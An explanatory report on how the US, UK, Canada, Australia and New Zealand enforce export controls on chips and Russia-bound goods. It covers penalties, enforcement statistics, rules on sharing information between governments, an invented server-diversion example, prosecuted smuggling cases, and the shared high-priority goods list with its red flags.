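Australia has a wider range of penalties than Britain for ordinary cases. According to *Deep Dives* (2024), a briefing for industry by Defence Export Controls, the Australian Border Force can send a warning letter or an infringement notice, which works like a traffic fine. One notice cost a company A$14,850 in December 2024. The Federal Police also work on serious cases, for which a court can imprison a person for up to ten years and fine them up to A$825,000, or fine a company up to A$4.125 million.

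In Canada, Global Affairs Canada issues permits, border officers examine shipments and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police investigate. Federal prosecutors can seek up to ten years in prison. New Zealand has the simplest system, in which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade decides on permits and the Customs Service enforces them at the border.

On 1 September 2024, Australia, Britain and the United States stopped requiring permits for much of the trade among themselves, as part of the AUKUS defence partnership. The arrangement replaced about 900 Australian permits a year for goods worth A$5 billion. Exporters must register, and must notify Defence Export Controls before they send anything out of Australia. Canada and New Zealand are not members.

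Australia created three new offences on the same day, with criminal penalties from March 2025. One applies to a person abroad who passes on Australian goods without a permit, much like the US rule on re-exports. But for dual-use items, it applies only to goods on the "sensitive" and "very sensitive" lists. The Australian government's explanatory statement records two deletions from the sensitive list in 2024 and no additions. If an Australian company legally exported etching equipment to Singapore and the buyer sent it on to China, the buyer would apparently not commit this offence.

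### What the enforcement figures count

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries between October 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped, and the other 1,786 took place afterwards. A check after shipment can reveal that servers are missing, and BIS can then refuse the buyer's next application, but it may be unable to recover the first shipment.

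During the same fiscal year, BIS detained 705 shipments, seized 232 and issued 455 warning letters. Its investigations led to the conviction of 65 people and companies, and prison sentences totaled 2,668 months. BIS also closed 53 civil cases with penalties of about $108 million. A settlement with the design-software company Cadence accounts for $95 million, so the other 52 cases averaged roughly $250,000. BIS also gives $108 million as its total for calendar 2025, and cites the increase from $10 million in 2024 as evidence of tougher enforcement, but the Cadence settlement accounts for most of that increase. The agency's $252 million penalty on the equipment maker Applied Materials, announced in February 2026, will similarly raise the next total.

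These totals cover all controlled goods and include some cases that have little to do with technology. Those convicted include people who smuggled guns to Mexico, sent a precision grinding machine to Russia, shipped toxins to China or filed false papers for a stolen-car ring. BIS does not say how many of its detentions, seizures or end-use checks involved chips, so the report does not show whether enforcement of the chip rules became more or less intensive.

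The British figures are equally broad. HMRC and Border Force made 172 seizures of strategic goods in 2025, down from 233 in 2024 and 266 in 2023. They also used catch-all powers to stop 77 shipments of unlisted goods. The UK government reports four compound settlements for the year, worth £4.29 million in total, and no convictions. There were only two convictions in the previous four years, with fines of £80,000 and £660.

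In February 2026 a British court in Leeds imposed a heavier sentence, jailing a company director for two years and one month for trying to export thermal rifle sights to Hong Kong, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/03* (2026). The director had declared them as "low-value cameras". Border Force seized three sights in February 2022 and five more in April 2023, and a search of his home found evidence of ten earlier shipments. The case took four years from the first seizure to the sentence, although it involved one exporter, one destination and goods that plainly needed a licence.

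According to the same notice, HMRC's criminal investigations rose from five in 2021–22 to 51 in 2024–25. The government's annual report counts only ten investigations under way in 2025 for suspected breaches of strategic export controls. The periods overlap only partly, and the larger figure probably includes sanctions investigations, though the notice does not define it. HMRC therefore opened many more cases of some kind after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the increase does not show that it looked harder for diverted technology.

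OTSI had not imposed a civil penalty by the end of March 2026. Its powers do not apply to breaches before October 2024, so they covered less than 18 months of conduct. During the last 12 of those months, OTSI received 178 reports of possible breaches, 156 of them about Russia. It closed 104 cases, found no breach in 41 and referred 40 to HMRC, some because they might be criminal and others because the conduct was too old for OTSI to pursue. Officials started only about 6 percent of its cases on their own initiative.

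Australia's most recent case shows how the lighter penalties work. The Australian Border Force's *Queensland mining equipment company fined more than $126,000 for illegal exports* (2026) describes Operation Gobletdust, which began in December 2024 when the country's sanctions office referred a manufacturer to the Border Force. Officers searched the company's premises in April 2025. They found evidence that it had knowingly sent sanctioned goods to Russia nine times through intermediary countries, and they seized goods worth A$48,210.

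The company received infringement notices in June 2026 and paid them. The fines were about A$14,000 per shipment, close to the standard amount for a company and far below the A$4.125 million that a court could have imposed on conviction. The Border Force got a result in 18 months without the uncertainty of a trial, but an exporter with a profitable Russian customer might treat a fine of that size as a cost of doing business.

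New Zealand publishes more about its permits than about their enforcement. MFAT processed 1,068 applications in 2024 and declined eight. Exporters tend not to apply for sales they expect the ministry to block, so the low refusal rate does not mean its checks are lax. The annual report gives no figures for seizures, investigations or prosecutions.

### New Zealand's proposed reform

New Zealand's list now includes technology for making advanced chips, but its law covers only some of the ways people transfer it. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *MFAT seeks submissions on strengthening New Zealand's Export Controls regime* explains that the regime applies to physical goods and electronic documents that cross the border, but not to other intangible transfers or to sensitive technology that changes hands inside the country. An engineer needs a permit to email a controlled design to a customer in China,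 but not to explain it to a foreign visitor in Wellington.

MFAT opened a public consultation in November 2025 on closing this gap. It proposed controls on knowledge transfers to people overseas, to foreigners in New Zealand, and by New Zealanders abroad, and on buyers' re-export of goods that have left New Zealand. It also proposed a scale of warnings and penalties to give officials options short of prosecution.

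The industry association ExportNZ accepted much of this in its *Submission on the Consultation on Export Controls Proposals* (2026). It agreed that New Zealand should not become a weak link in supply chains and supported graduated penalties. The submission quotes MFAT's estimate that the proposals would affect "dozens of export companies, rather than hundreds". ExportNZ wanted exemptions for some countries and a trusted-supplier scheme for transfers within New Zealand. It did not support the re-export proposal, because some of its members thought it unrealistic to demand an end-user certificate for every onward sale.

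That objection concerns the proposal most relevant to diversion. Without a re-export rule, New Zealand loses legal control of a machine once the first foreign buyer has it, and its officials must rely on that buyer's government or on US law. The consultation closed on 16 January 2026. MFAT was still reviewing the submissions around the middle of the year, according to its *Consultation on Export Controls Proposals*. The ministry could add lithography machines to its list in July 2026 without parliament, but the reform, which would extend the law to conversations and re-exports, needs legislation.

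### What the United States supplies and what it lacks

The United States provides most of the five countries' visible enforcement capacity abroad. BIS export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of the agency's end-use checks in fiscal 2025. The British government reports nothing comparable. Its inspectors made 383 compliance checks in 2025, up from 270 the year before, but they checked companies that hold British licences, not those companies' foreign customers. When HMRC needs to verify a foreign site, such as a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur, its best option may be to ask the nearest American officer. BIS says it greatly increased its enforcement staff in 2026 but does not give a number.

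Because US controls apply to AI chips almost everywhere, an American prosecutor can charge a distributor in Singapore who has never dealt with a US company. To bring a case, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officials generally need goods in their territory, an exporter or broker of their own nationality, or an earlier permit. Much of the traffic in AI chips does not pass through any of those four countries, so the United States would often have to bring the case even if all five countries had identical control lists.

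The partners can inspect shipments on their own soil, and they also hold information that Washington does not automatically see. In Britain, exporters can ask the Export Control Joint Unit whether it has concerns about a prospective customer. In 2025 the unit answered 9,827 such enquiries and sent 1,085 letters advising the exporter to apply for a licence. Many enquiries come before any sale, so they can show that an unfamiliar company is approaching one supplier after another.

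British banks, law firms and money transfer businesses must report suspected breaches of trade sanctions to OTSI, and 111 of last year's 178 reports came from sectors with that duty. A bank may notice that a customer's payments do not match the customer's declared trade, even if the goods never pass through Britain. But most of these reports concern Russia, and the duty does not cover breaches of US chip controls.

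Permit applications show MFAT which foreign companies want controlled goods from New Zealand. In 2024 it approved 27 permits for exports to China, 24 each for Malaysia and Singapore, and 21 for Taiwan. Most of these were probably unrelated to semiconductors. But if BIS were investigating a distributor in Singapore, it could be useful to know that the distributor had described its business differently to MFAT.

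Customs services have a record of nearly everything that leaves the country, but they cannot examine it all. In the 2024 industry briefing, the Australian Border Force said its work is difficult because exporters use the wrong product codes, declarations can arrive shortly before the goods depart, and officers assess declarations by hand. Dual-use items take the most work, because a description such as "computer parts" could fit an office machine or an AI server. Officers in Sydney could find a suspicious crate much more easily if BIS gave them the exporter's name and the container number.

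## How information from one government becomes a case in another

Whether BIS may give officials in Sydney the exporter's name and the container number depends on where it got them. A licence file, a customs record, a bank's report and an intercepted message can all identify the same shipment, but different rules apply to each.

### Where a tip starts

A licence application gives officials the most detail, because the applicant has to name the buyer, the final user and the intended use. If BIS refuses it, the buyer may try again through a dealer in another country, and officials there can use the refused application to know what to look for. But a smuggler who declares a destination that needs no licence does not file an application.

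Customs records cover far more trade in less detail. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) examines more than a million export declarations a year, according to a news release from the RCMP (2025), Canada's federal police. Few of these checks stop a shipment or lead to a penalty. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) record that CBSA had reviewed more than 1,500 shipments bound for Russia since the 2022 invasion. It fined exporters 14 times and recommended six shipments for seizure, and shippers withdrew another eight. Together, these outcomes amount to under 2 percent of the shipments reviewed, even though a Russian destination was itself a warning sign.

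*The Trade, Aircraft and Shipping Sanctions (Civil Enforcement) Regulations 2024* require British banks and law firms to report a suspected breach of trade sanctions as soon as practicable and to give their grounds for suspicion. A bank sees the payment and perhaps an invoice, so its report may name the right company but not describe the goods usefully.

An intercepted message may be the best evidence of intent, since a buyer who lies to customs and the bank still has to tell the freight agent where the goods are going. The intelligence agency that holds the message must first decide to tell an investigator in its own country about it. The United States created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center for this purpose in 2010. The executive order that set it up, published by GovInfo, calls it a "conduit" between law enforcement and the intelligence agencies.

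### Whether the holder may pass it on

The US Export Control Reform Act protects most of what BIS learns from exporters. Its confidentiality clause, which FindLaw reproduces, covers information from licence applications, reporting requirements and enforcement work. BIS must withhold this information from "public disclosure" unless the commerce secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest. But US agencies must share licensing and enforcement information with each other when they need it for enforcement, according to the text of the act on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site.

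The clause does not make clear how it applies to foreign governments. A confidential note to Canadian customs is arguably not public disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* took a similar view of an older export statute, concluding that the Commerce Department could give licence data to US police and intelligence agencies without a national-interest finding, but those agencies belong to the same government. A newer statute on American investment in foreign technology, also on CustomsMobile, explicitly allows confidential disclosure to the government of a US "ally or partner". A cautious BIS official would therefore get the secretary's finding before sharing information abroad, especially since federal employees who disclose business secrets without authority commit a crime.

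The Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 forbids HMRC officials to disclose information they hold except for listed reasons, and an official who wrongly reveals information about an identifiable trader can go to prison for up to two years. For foreign cases, the main exception is in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which allows disclosure for a criminal investigation in Britain or elsewhere. HMRC can therefore answer a question about one suspect distributor more easily than it can hand over a year of export declarations for American analysts to search.

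The 2024 regulations give OTSI separate powers and allow other British public authorities to give it information that helps it enforce sanctions. OTSI (2025) reports that it has used its own powers to share information with "international counterparts", but does not name the counterparts or the cases. OTSI (2026) describes the Trade Sanctions Quad, a roughly quarterly meeting with the European Union, the United States and Japan. Australia, Canada and New Zealand are not members, and OTSI's account of its international work does not mention the E5.

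Canadian, Australian and New Zealand customs officers generally need an agreement before they can share much. Section 107 of Canada's Customs Act lets officials give customs information to a foreign government under a treaty or other written arrangement, and only for the purposes it sets out. The Australian Border Force Act 2015 makes unauthorised disclosure an offence but allows disclosure to foreign agencies under certain conditions. New Zealand's Customs and Excise Act 2018 lets the head of the customs service share information with overseas authorities, normally under a written agreement. The E5's public statements are probably too vague to serve as such an arrangement, although an unpublished memorandum between the agencies could.

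Officials can instead rely on the older customs mutual assistance agreements that the United States has with each of the other four countries. Under these, one customs service can ask another for a declaration or an invoice, or can volunteer a warning. The recipient must keep the information confidential and use it only for agreed purposes. A service can refuse a request that would harm its country's security or sovereignty.

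The US government has also signed agreements specifically on export enforcement, perhaps because BIS is not a customs service. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New era for export enforcement likely to endure, official says* lists such agreements with the European Union, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. BIS made a joint commitment with Canada in June 2022 to share information, inspect and seize shipments, and coordinate investigations (Canada Border Services Agency, 2022).

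Intelligence is also subject to originator control, under which the agency that collected it decides who else may see it and how they may use it. If Australia gives a report to the United States and BIS wants to send it to Canadian customs, BIS must ask Australia first, even though Canada is a Five Eyes member. Australia may refuse, or it may clear a short version, known as a tear line, that gives the container number but leaves out how anyone learned it. Financial intelligence units, which collect banks' reports of suspicious payments, similarly require recipients to get consent before passing information on.

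### From a match to a detained shipment

A tip is of little use until the receiving government can connect it to a shipment. This can be hard because company names change in translation, the papers may name a freight agent instead of the buyer, and the goods may be about to leave. Exporters shipping goods from Canada by air have to report them only two hours before loading.

BIS tried to shorten this step by placing its own staff with Canadian officers. In a Toronto speech, *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, Axelrod (2023) described quarterly meetings of senior officials and an analyst whom BIS had stationed in Ottawa on a rotating basis since the previous summer. CBSA later acknowledged that BIS employees had worked inside its counter-proliferation unit since at least March 2023 (Baker McKenzie, *Canada commits to enforcement of export controls*, 2023). An analyst in the same office can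 ask a Canadian colleague whether a name appears in the export records and pass on to Washington whatever the colleague is allowed to share.

Axelrod gave one example of a result, from a temporary posting in 2022, when BIS and the CBSA unit worked with US Customs and Border Protection to stop a shipment of drone antennas "on the tarmac in Alaska". He did not name the exporter or destination, or mention any charges. The Canadians presumably supplied information, and the Americans made the stop on their own soil under their own law. The example clearly shows cooperation over electronics, but it was bilateral and predated the E5.

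If the goods are in Canada, CBSA needs a reason under Canadian law to hold them. Section 101 of the Customs Act allows officers to detain goods until they are satisfied that the export complies with the act and any other Canadian law that controls exports. Baker McKenzie advised exporters in 2023 to have technical specifications and certificates of origin ready, because local authorities may hold goods while they work out whether a control applies. If the papers are accurate and no Canadian control applies, the officers must release the shipment, even if they believe its next journey will break US law.

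### From a lead to evidence

Investigators use a lead to decide where to look, but evidence has to persuade a court and survive a challenge from the defence. An anonymous call can be an excellent lead, but a prosecutor usually needs documents that someone can authenticate, goods that officers have kept in proper custody, and witnesses who can be questioned. Investigators therefore rebuild the case from ordinary sources. After a tip about a container, for example, they photograph the serial numbers of the machines inside, ask the manufacturer who bought them, and obtain the buyer's bank records through a court order.

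Getting records from another country for a criminal case usually requires mutual legal assistance, a formal request from one government to another. The United States has treaties for this with Canada, Britain and Australia, while New Zealand assists under its own 1992 statute. To get emails and invoices from a Vancouver company, an American prosecutor sends a request through the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs to its Canadian counterpart. A Canadian judge must order the company to produce the records and then approve sending them abroad. This often takes months, and either government may delay a request that interferes with its own investigation. The treaty with Canada is especially useful in chip cases because Canada can help even if the conduct would not be a crime there.

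Britain and Australia also have newer agreements with the United States that let investigators in serious cases order data directly from technology companies in the other country. Such orders are faster, but the agreements limit whose data each side can seek.

Secret material is harder to use. If the best proof of a director's knowledge is an intercepted call, prosecutors in all five countries can ask a judge to keep it from the defence, but they generally cannot then use it to convict.

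In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve a summary or an agreed statement of facts in place of a secret document. If the judge finds that the substitute would be unfair and the government still refuses to disclose the original, the judge can dismiss the charge.

British prosecutors can claim public interest immunity to withhold material, but if a fair trial requires disclosure, they must disclose it or drop the case. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 keeps almost all British intercepts out of court. Judges may admit some intercepts that a foreign agency lawfully made in its own country, so an American recording could sometimes be used where a British recording of the same call could not.

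In Canada, a Federal Court judge decides what the defence in a criminal trial may see, and a different judge usually conducts the trial. The attorney general can override an order to disclose, and the trial judge can respond by halting the prosecution. Australia's National Security Information Act of 2004 provides for closed hearings on secret evidence. In 2022, New Zealand passed its own statute on security information in court.

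A further problem is that the prosecuting government may not be free to disclose a foreign partner's intelligence. If a Canadian judge ruled that the defence needed an Australian report and Australia objected to disclosing it, Canadian prosecutors might have to abandon the case. Intelligence agencies therefore have good reason to supply only leads, and police to ask for as little of the underlying intelligence as possible.

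### Charging, extraditing or listing

Once investigators have evidence, prosecutors still need custody of the defendant. Extradition generally requires double criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries, which matters when their export controls differ. In 2020 a Canadian court considered the US request to extradite Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, whom American prosecutors accused of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Canada did not have the same Iran sanctions, but the judge held that the alleged deception would be fraud in Canada. In a chip case, American prosecutors could likewise rely on a lie to a manufacturer or bank, if they can prove it.

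Even a successful request can take years to produce a result. Australian authorities arrested Jin Guanghua, a Chinese national, in March 2023 as he tried to leave for China. He pleaded guilty in Washington in June 2026 over a scheme to sell tobacco to North Korea and was sentenced to 48 months in prison, with credit for time served, according to Willkie's *Chinese national pleads guilty for role in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme* (2026).

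Regulators can act without proving a crime. BIS can add a company to the Entity List if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company is a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and it can rely on classified reports. A listing makes sense when the intelligence is good but the evidence for a prosecution is weak, although it cannot recover goods that have already gone.

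### An invented example: 40 servers for Malaysia

The following case is invented. In January 2027 a distributor in Vancouver buys 40 US-made AI servers for $12 million and tells the manufacturer that they are for a data centre in British Columbia. The real customer is a Malaysian firm whose parent company is headquartered in Shenzhen. A sale to a genuine Canadian user would not need a US licence, but this one does, both because the customer has a Chinese parent and because BIS has required licences for Malaysia since November 2026.

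| Government | What it knows | Why it does not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer's sale to Vancouver; last year's refused licence application, naming the Malaysian firm and its parent | The sale names a Canadian user, so nothing connects it to the refused application |
| Canada | An import record; then an export declaration for "network equipment" going to the Malaysian firm | Malaysia is an ordinary market, and Canadian officials do not know about the parent |
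| United Kingdom | An enquiry from a British dealer whom the Malaysian firm asked for the same servers | The dealer dropped the sale |
| Australia | An intercepted call about "40 units" that will continue from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen | The callers name neither the seller nor the product |
| New Zealand | A permit application for four servers, in which the firm claims to supply universities | The order is small and the use is plausible |

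Together, these records show a firm with a Chinese parent looking for the same servers in several countries after a US refusal. The quantity mentioned in the intercepted call, 40, matches the sale to Vancouver. This justifies opening the crates, but it isn't proof, since 40 is an ordinary quantity.

BIS obtains permission to disclose the refused application and asks Australia to clear a tear line, a version of the intelligence that can be shared more widely, about the call. The BIS analyst in Ottawa gives the Malaysian firm's name to CBSA, which finds the export declaration and learns that the goods are due to fly on Friday. Officers detain the goods because the declared description, "network equipment", appears to be false. The serial numbers match the manufacturer's records.

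Canada now has a possible customs offence, but the export itself may be lawful there under the general permit for US-origin goods. If the distributor had described the servers accurately, CBSA might have had no reason to keep them. American prosecutors could charge the distributor's director with conspiring to break US export law, but they would have to request his emails from Canada and then persuade a Canadian court that his lie to the manufacturer was also a crime in Canada. BIS could put the Malaysian firm on the Entity List without waiting for a trial.

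The scheme could still succeed if one step took too long. If Canberra cleared the tear line on Monday, after the servers had left, only Malaysian officers could stop them in Kuala Lumpur. BIS could send an officer to look for the servers if Malaysia agreed, but the officer might not find them.

### Brooklyn: electronics for Russia

Actual cases show less cooperation between governments than the invented one, at least in public. Nikolay Goltsev and Kristina Puzyreva, a married couple prosecuted in Brooklyn, lived in Montreal, but American agencies appear to have done most of the work on the case.

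Goltsev took orders from Russian defence and technology companies and bought the parts from American suppliers, often under the names "Nick Stevens" or "Gio Ross". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Brooklyn Resident and Two Russian-Canadian Nationals Charged with Massive Sanctions Evasion* (2023), two Brooklyn companies made more than 300 shipments worth about $7 million. The goods, which included semiconductors and integrated circuits, went through intermediaries in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates. Ukrainian forces later captured Russian weapons and other equipment that contained components with the same part numbers.

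US officials detained one package at John F. Kennedy airport in New York, and in November 2022 Goltsev and a co-defendant discussed it in messages. Goltsev wrote that in future they should load from several companies, "not to attract attention". The detention warned the smugglers, but it also prompted messages that prosecutors could quote. Almost a year later, agents arrested the couple at a Manhattan hotel during their visit to the co-defendant. Prosecutors did not need to extradite the couple from Canada because they had already crossed the border.

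Puzyreva received 24 months in July 2024 for conspiring to launder the proceeds, and Goltsev later received 40 months for conspiring to violate export controls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison* reports that the government seized about $1.68 million. That release, issued in January 2025, dates Goltsev's sentencing to the day it was issued, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives the date as 5 February.

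The prosecutors announced the result with Homeland Security Investigations, the FBI and BIS, and thanked US Customs and Border Protection and the Office of International Affairs, which handles legal requests to other countries. The prosecutors may well have sought evidence abroad, but they did not say where. The announcements credit no Canadian agency and do not mention the E5.

Two US task forces handled the case: the Disruptive Technology Strike Force and Task Force KleptoCapture, which dealt with sanctions and other measures against Russia. The attorney general disbanded KleptoCapture in February 2025, while the strike force continued, according to the New York Law Journal's *In the ‘Strike Zone’* (2025).

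### Texas: AI chips addressed to Canada

Operation Gatekeeper is closer to the invented example. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 processors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Wire transfers from China provided more than $50 million to finance the scheme.

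Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong of New York and Benlin Yuan, a Canadian citizen from Mississauga, Ontario, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. They allege that Gong's workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN", and that the shipping papers described the processors as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly organised inspectors for a Hong Kong logistics company and told them not to mention China. After US authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly helped prepare a story to get it released.

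In some cases the conspirators also allegedly declared Canada as the final destination while arranging to send the goods on to Hong Kong, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). US authorities seized about $30 million in equipment addressed to an air freight facility near Toronto's main airport, as Unpublished's *Canadian accused of illegal US$30M plot to export Nvidia's high-tech AI chips* (2025) reports. A false Canadian destination helps a smuggler avoid the US licence application that might expose the buyer.

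BIS and Homeland Security Investigations in Dallas investigated the case with the FBI's New York and Washington offices. The Justice Department credits no Canadian agency. CBSA may have helped without public credit, but US agencies could also have used American records alone to stop a shipment before it crossed the border. The case shows why the United States might want Canadian help, but it does not establish that the United States received any.

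FBI agents arrested Yuan in Virginia in November 2025, so this case did not require extradition from Canada either. A judge then unexpectedly ordered his release on bail, and prosecutors in two states fought the order, arguing that he would flee, according to Unpublished's *Canadian businessman called national security danger as U.S. scrambles to keep him* (2025). Yuan and Gong pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports. On the day prosecutors announced the case, the US government said it would allow one of the models involved to be exported to China. That may make it harder to persuade a jury that the earlier shipments were dangerous, though it does not make them legal.

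### Toronto: a Canadian prosecution with American help

The RCMP's case against Anton Trofimov is better evidence of cooperation between two E5 members. Prosecutors charged Trofimov, a Toronto businessman, with supplying restricted goods to Russia between July and December 2022 and with possessing the proceeds of crime. The law firm Osler (2025) describes the goods as microelectronics identified as components of the Orlan-10, a Russian military drone.

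Much of the information about Trofimov was public before his arrest. In December 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, published a report that used trade data to trace supplies for the drone. According to Global News' *Toronto man accused of supplying Russia's drone program* (2025), the report named his company, Asia Pacific Links, as the largest supplier to a sanctioned Russian importer. It also recorded 800 export-controlled cellular modules that the company sent to that importer between June and August 2022.

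The United States imposed sanctions on Trofimov and his company in May 2023. CP24's *Canadian businessman arrested for allegedly exporting banned tech to Russia* (2025) reports that Canadian police searched a Toronto home that October but did not arrest him until May 2025. The two-year gap between the US sanctions and the Canadian charges is unsurprising, because Canadian prosecutors must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt and needed the attorney general's consent. This was also the first prosecution under Canada's Russia sanctions regulations, so they had no earlier case to follow. Trofimov was released on bail, and the charges remain allegations.

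The RCMP described a three-year investigation, which would have begun around mid-2022, before the think tank's report and a year before the Ottawa agreement. It named BIS and the FBI among its partners in countering illicit technology trade, alongside CBSA, Canada's foreign ministry and its financial intelligence unit, but did not specify what either American agency contributed to this case. The head of the FBI's Miami office called the arrest an example of "close collaboration with our Canadian partners", but neither he nor the RCMP credited the E5.

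## The shared list of high-priority goods and its use against Russia

The researchers who named Anton Trofimov's company had followed the parts of a Russian drone through trade data. Customs services can do this on a larger scale if they agree on which goods to follow. *Exporting Commercial Goods*, which the Export Enforcement Five issued for companies and universities in September 2023, is the group's most detailed publication. It lists 45 product codes covering goods that Russia needs for its weapons and describes the kinds of buyer most likely to be supplying them to Russia.

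The codes come from the Harmonized System (HS), the classification that customs services use for traded goods. The first six digits are identical worldwide, and exporters put them on invoices and customs declarations. In 8542.31, for instance, 85 stands for electrical machinery, 8542 for integrated circuits, and the full code for processors and controllers. Governments use the system to set tariffs and compile statistics, so a code identifies a kind of product but provides little information about how powerful it is.

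### From wreckage to 50 codes

According to the European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024), officials chose the codes to cover parts found in Russian weapon systems, such as the Kalibr cruise missile, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 helicopter, and goods that Russia needs to develop or build such systems. The current version has 50 codes in four tiers, two of which are subdivided.

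| Tier | Codes | Examples | Reason for the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits: processors and controllers (8542.31), memories (8542.32), amplifiers (8542.33), others (8542.39) | Critical to precision-guided weapons; no Russian production; few makers worldwide |
| 2 | 5 | Network equipment, radio navigation aids, capacitors | Russia may make some but prefers Western products |
| 3.A | 16 | Transistors, diodes, connectors, cameras, computer processing units | Found in weapons, but more countries supply them |
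| 3.B | 9 | Bearings, optical sights, aircraft parts | Mechanical and other components |
| 4.A | 11 | Machines for making wafers and chips, printed circuits, oscilloscopes | Needed to make and test electronics |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled lathes and milling machines | Needed to make precise metal parts |

The nine codes in tiers 1 and 2 have the highest priority. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) explains that the goods under these codes have extensive commercial uses but are also found in Russian missiles and drones, and that US rules on them are the most comprehensive.

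The European Commission's earlier version of the list (2023) had 38 codes. The United States, Britain, the EU and Japan released an update on 19 September 2023, after a meeting in Washington (BIS, *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia’s Illegal Invasion*, 2023). They added seven codes, including ones for bearings and navigation antennae, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2023). A week later, the E5 issued its guidance with the same 45 codes. In February 2024 the list gained the five machine-tool codes.

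The shared list does not seem to have grown since. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a series from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, still listed 50 codes in July 2026 (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). In its latest change, in August 2024, the British government added Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin translations to the existing Russian and Turkish ones (UK government, 2023). The EU has meanwhile expanded its own list of militarily useful goods, adding laboratory glassware and some high-performance lubricants in 2026.

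The E5 therefore adopted an existing list. The G7's *Preventing Russian Export Control and Sanctions Evasion* (2024) credits it to the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, only two of which are E5 members. The five added a review of export records for the tier 1 and tier 2 codes, and advice based on that review. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also publicly backed the codes.

The list does not itself ban anything. The E5 guidance says that the members have either restricted the goods or "increased scrutiny" of them, which allows for differences between their own controls.

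### Warning signs for exporters

In their review, the five governments found three suspicious patterns among importers outside the Global Export Control Coalition, the group of economies with similar controls on Russia. Some companies had received no exports before the invasion of 24 February 2022. Others had bought goods before that date, but none under the nine priority codes. A third group had bought priority goods before the invasion and sharply increased its orders afterward.

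The governments ask exporters to check when a new customer was incorporated, whether its business fits the order, and whether its address is a private house. They also list nine red flags. For example, a customer may refuse to name its bank or the final user, pay far above the market price, or make small payments from one foreign account to several similar suppliers. The goods may also be consigned to a mail centre or a logistics company that has no use for them. The governments acknowledge that no single red flag is conclusive.

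Later guidance covers newer evasion methods. The G7 warns of goods that leave under one HS code and arrive in a third country under another, and of customers who export once and then disappear. The UK government's *Countering Russian sanctions evasion* (2025) gives the example of a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. It also names 14 places where exporters should consider extra checks, including China (with Hong Kong and Macau), India, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and several Central Asian countries. The government revised the country list again in March 2026. The Australian Sanctions Office's *Advisory Note* (2023), updated in July 2026, describes similar warning signs but gives no HS codes.

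The most distinctive test, a company's date of incorporation, is becoming less useful. In September 2023, a distributor founded after the invasion was at most 19 months old. By late 2026, such a distributor could be nearly five years old, with a real website and a trading history, and many legitimate companies are younger than that. A careful smuggler can also buy a dormant company that predates the war.

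### How officials screen trade data

Britain's Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation starts with goods and countries, examining exports to a wide range of countries and then those countries' exports to Russia. Its analysis includes the shared list but goes well beyond it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials are studying radio navigation aids, code 8526.91, in one transit country.

| Illustrative figures, in units | 2021 | 2023 | Change |
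|---|---|---|---|
| Exports from coalition countries to the transit country, as the exporters' customs services recorded them | 10,000 | 18,000 | +8,000 |
| The same trade, as the transit country recorded its imports | 9,900 | 13,000 | +3,100 |
| The transit country's exports to Russia | 500 | 6,500 | +6,000 |

Officials can compare the coalition countries' records of exports to the transit country with that country's import records. The two nearly agree for 2021, but for 2023 the export records show 5,000 more units than the import records. Those goods may have crossed the transit country without formally entering it, arrived under a different code or gone straight to Russia.

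The other comparison divides the growth in the transit country's exports to Russia by the growth in its imports from the coalition. The coalition's figures give 6,000 ÷ 8,000, or 75 percent. *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), a study from the French research centre CEPII, uses a similar ratio, called the re-exportation rate. The rate does not show that the same units were re-exported, since the transit country may have sold Russia Chinese goods and kept the Western ones. Using the country's own import figures, the rate would be 194 percent, so some of the goods sent to Russia must have come from elsewhere or escaped the import records.

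Published trade statistics identify countries but not buyers, so officials next search their own export declarations for buyers' names. Suppose a firm registered in April 2022 bought 1,000 units from each of the five E5 countries. Each order might look normal alone, but together they make up 5,000 of the 8,000 extra units. The E5 could add most to national screening by pooling these declarations, if its members are allowed to share them. They have not said whether they do this or only exchange conclusions.

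Such a lead can prompt customs officers to hold the firm's next shipment, or BIS to put the firm on the Entity List. The UK government says the published lists of goods and destinations also inform decisions on when to require a licence under its new Sanctions End-Use Controls. The Department for Business and Trade's *NTE 2025/03* (2025) refers to guidance on how much risk British licensing officers will accept when an exporter wants to send goods on the shared list abroad as stock, without knowing who the final user will be.

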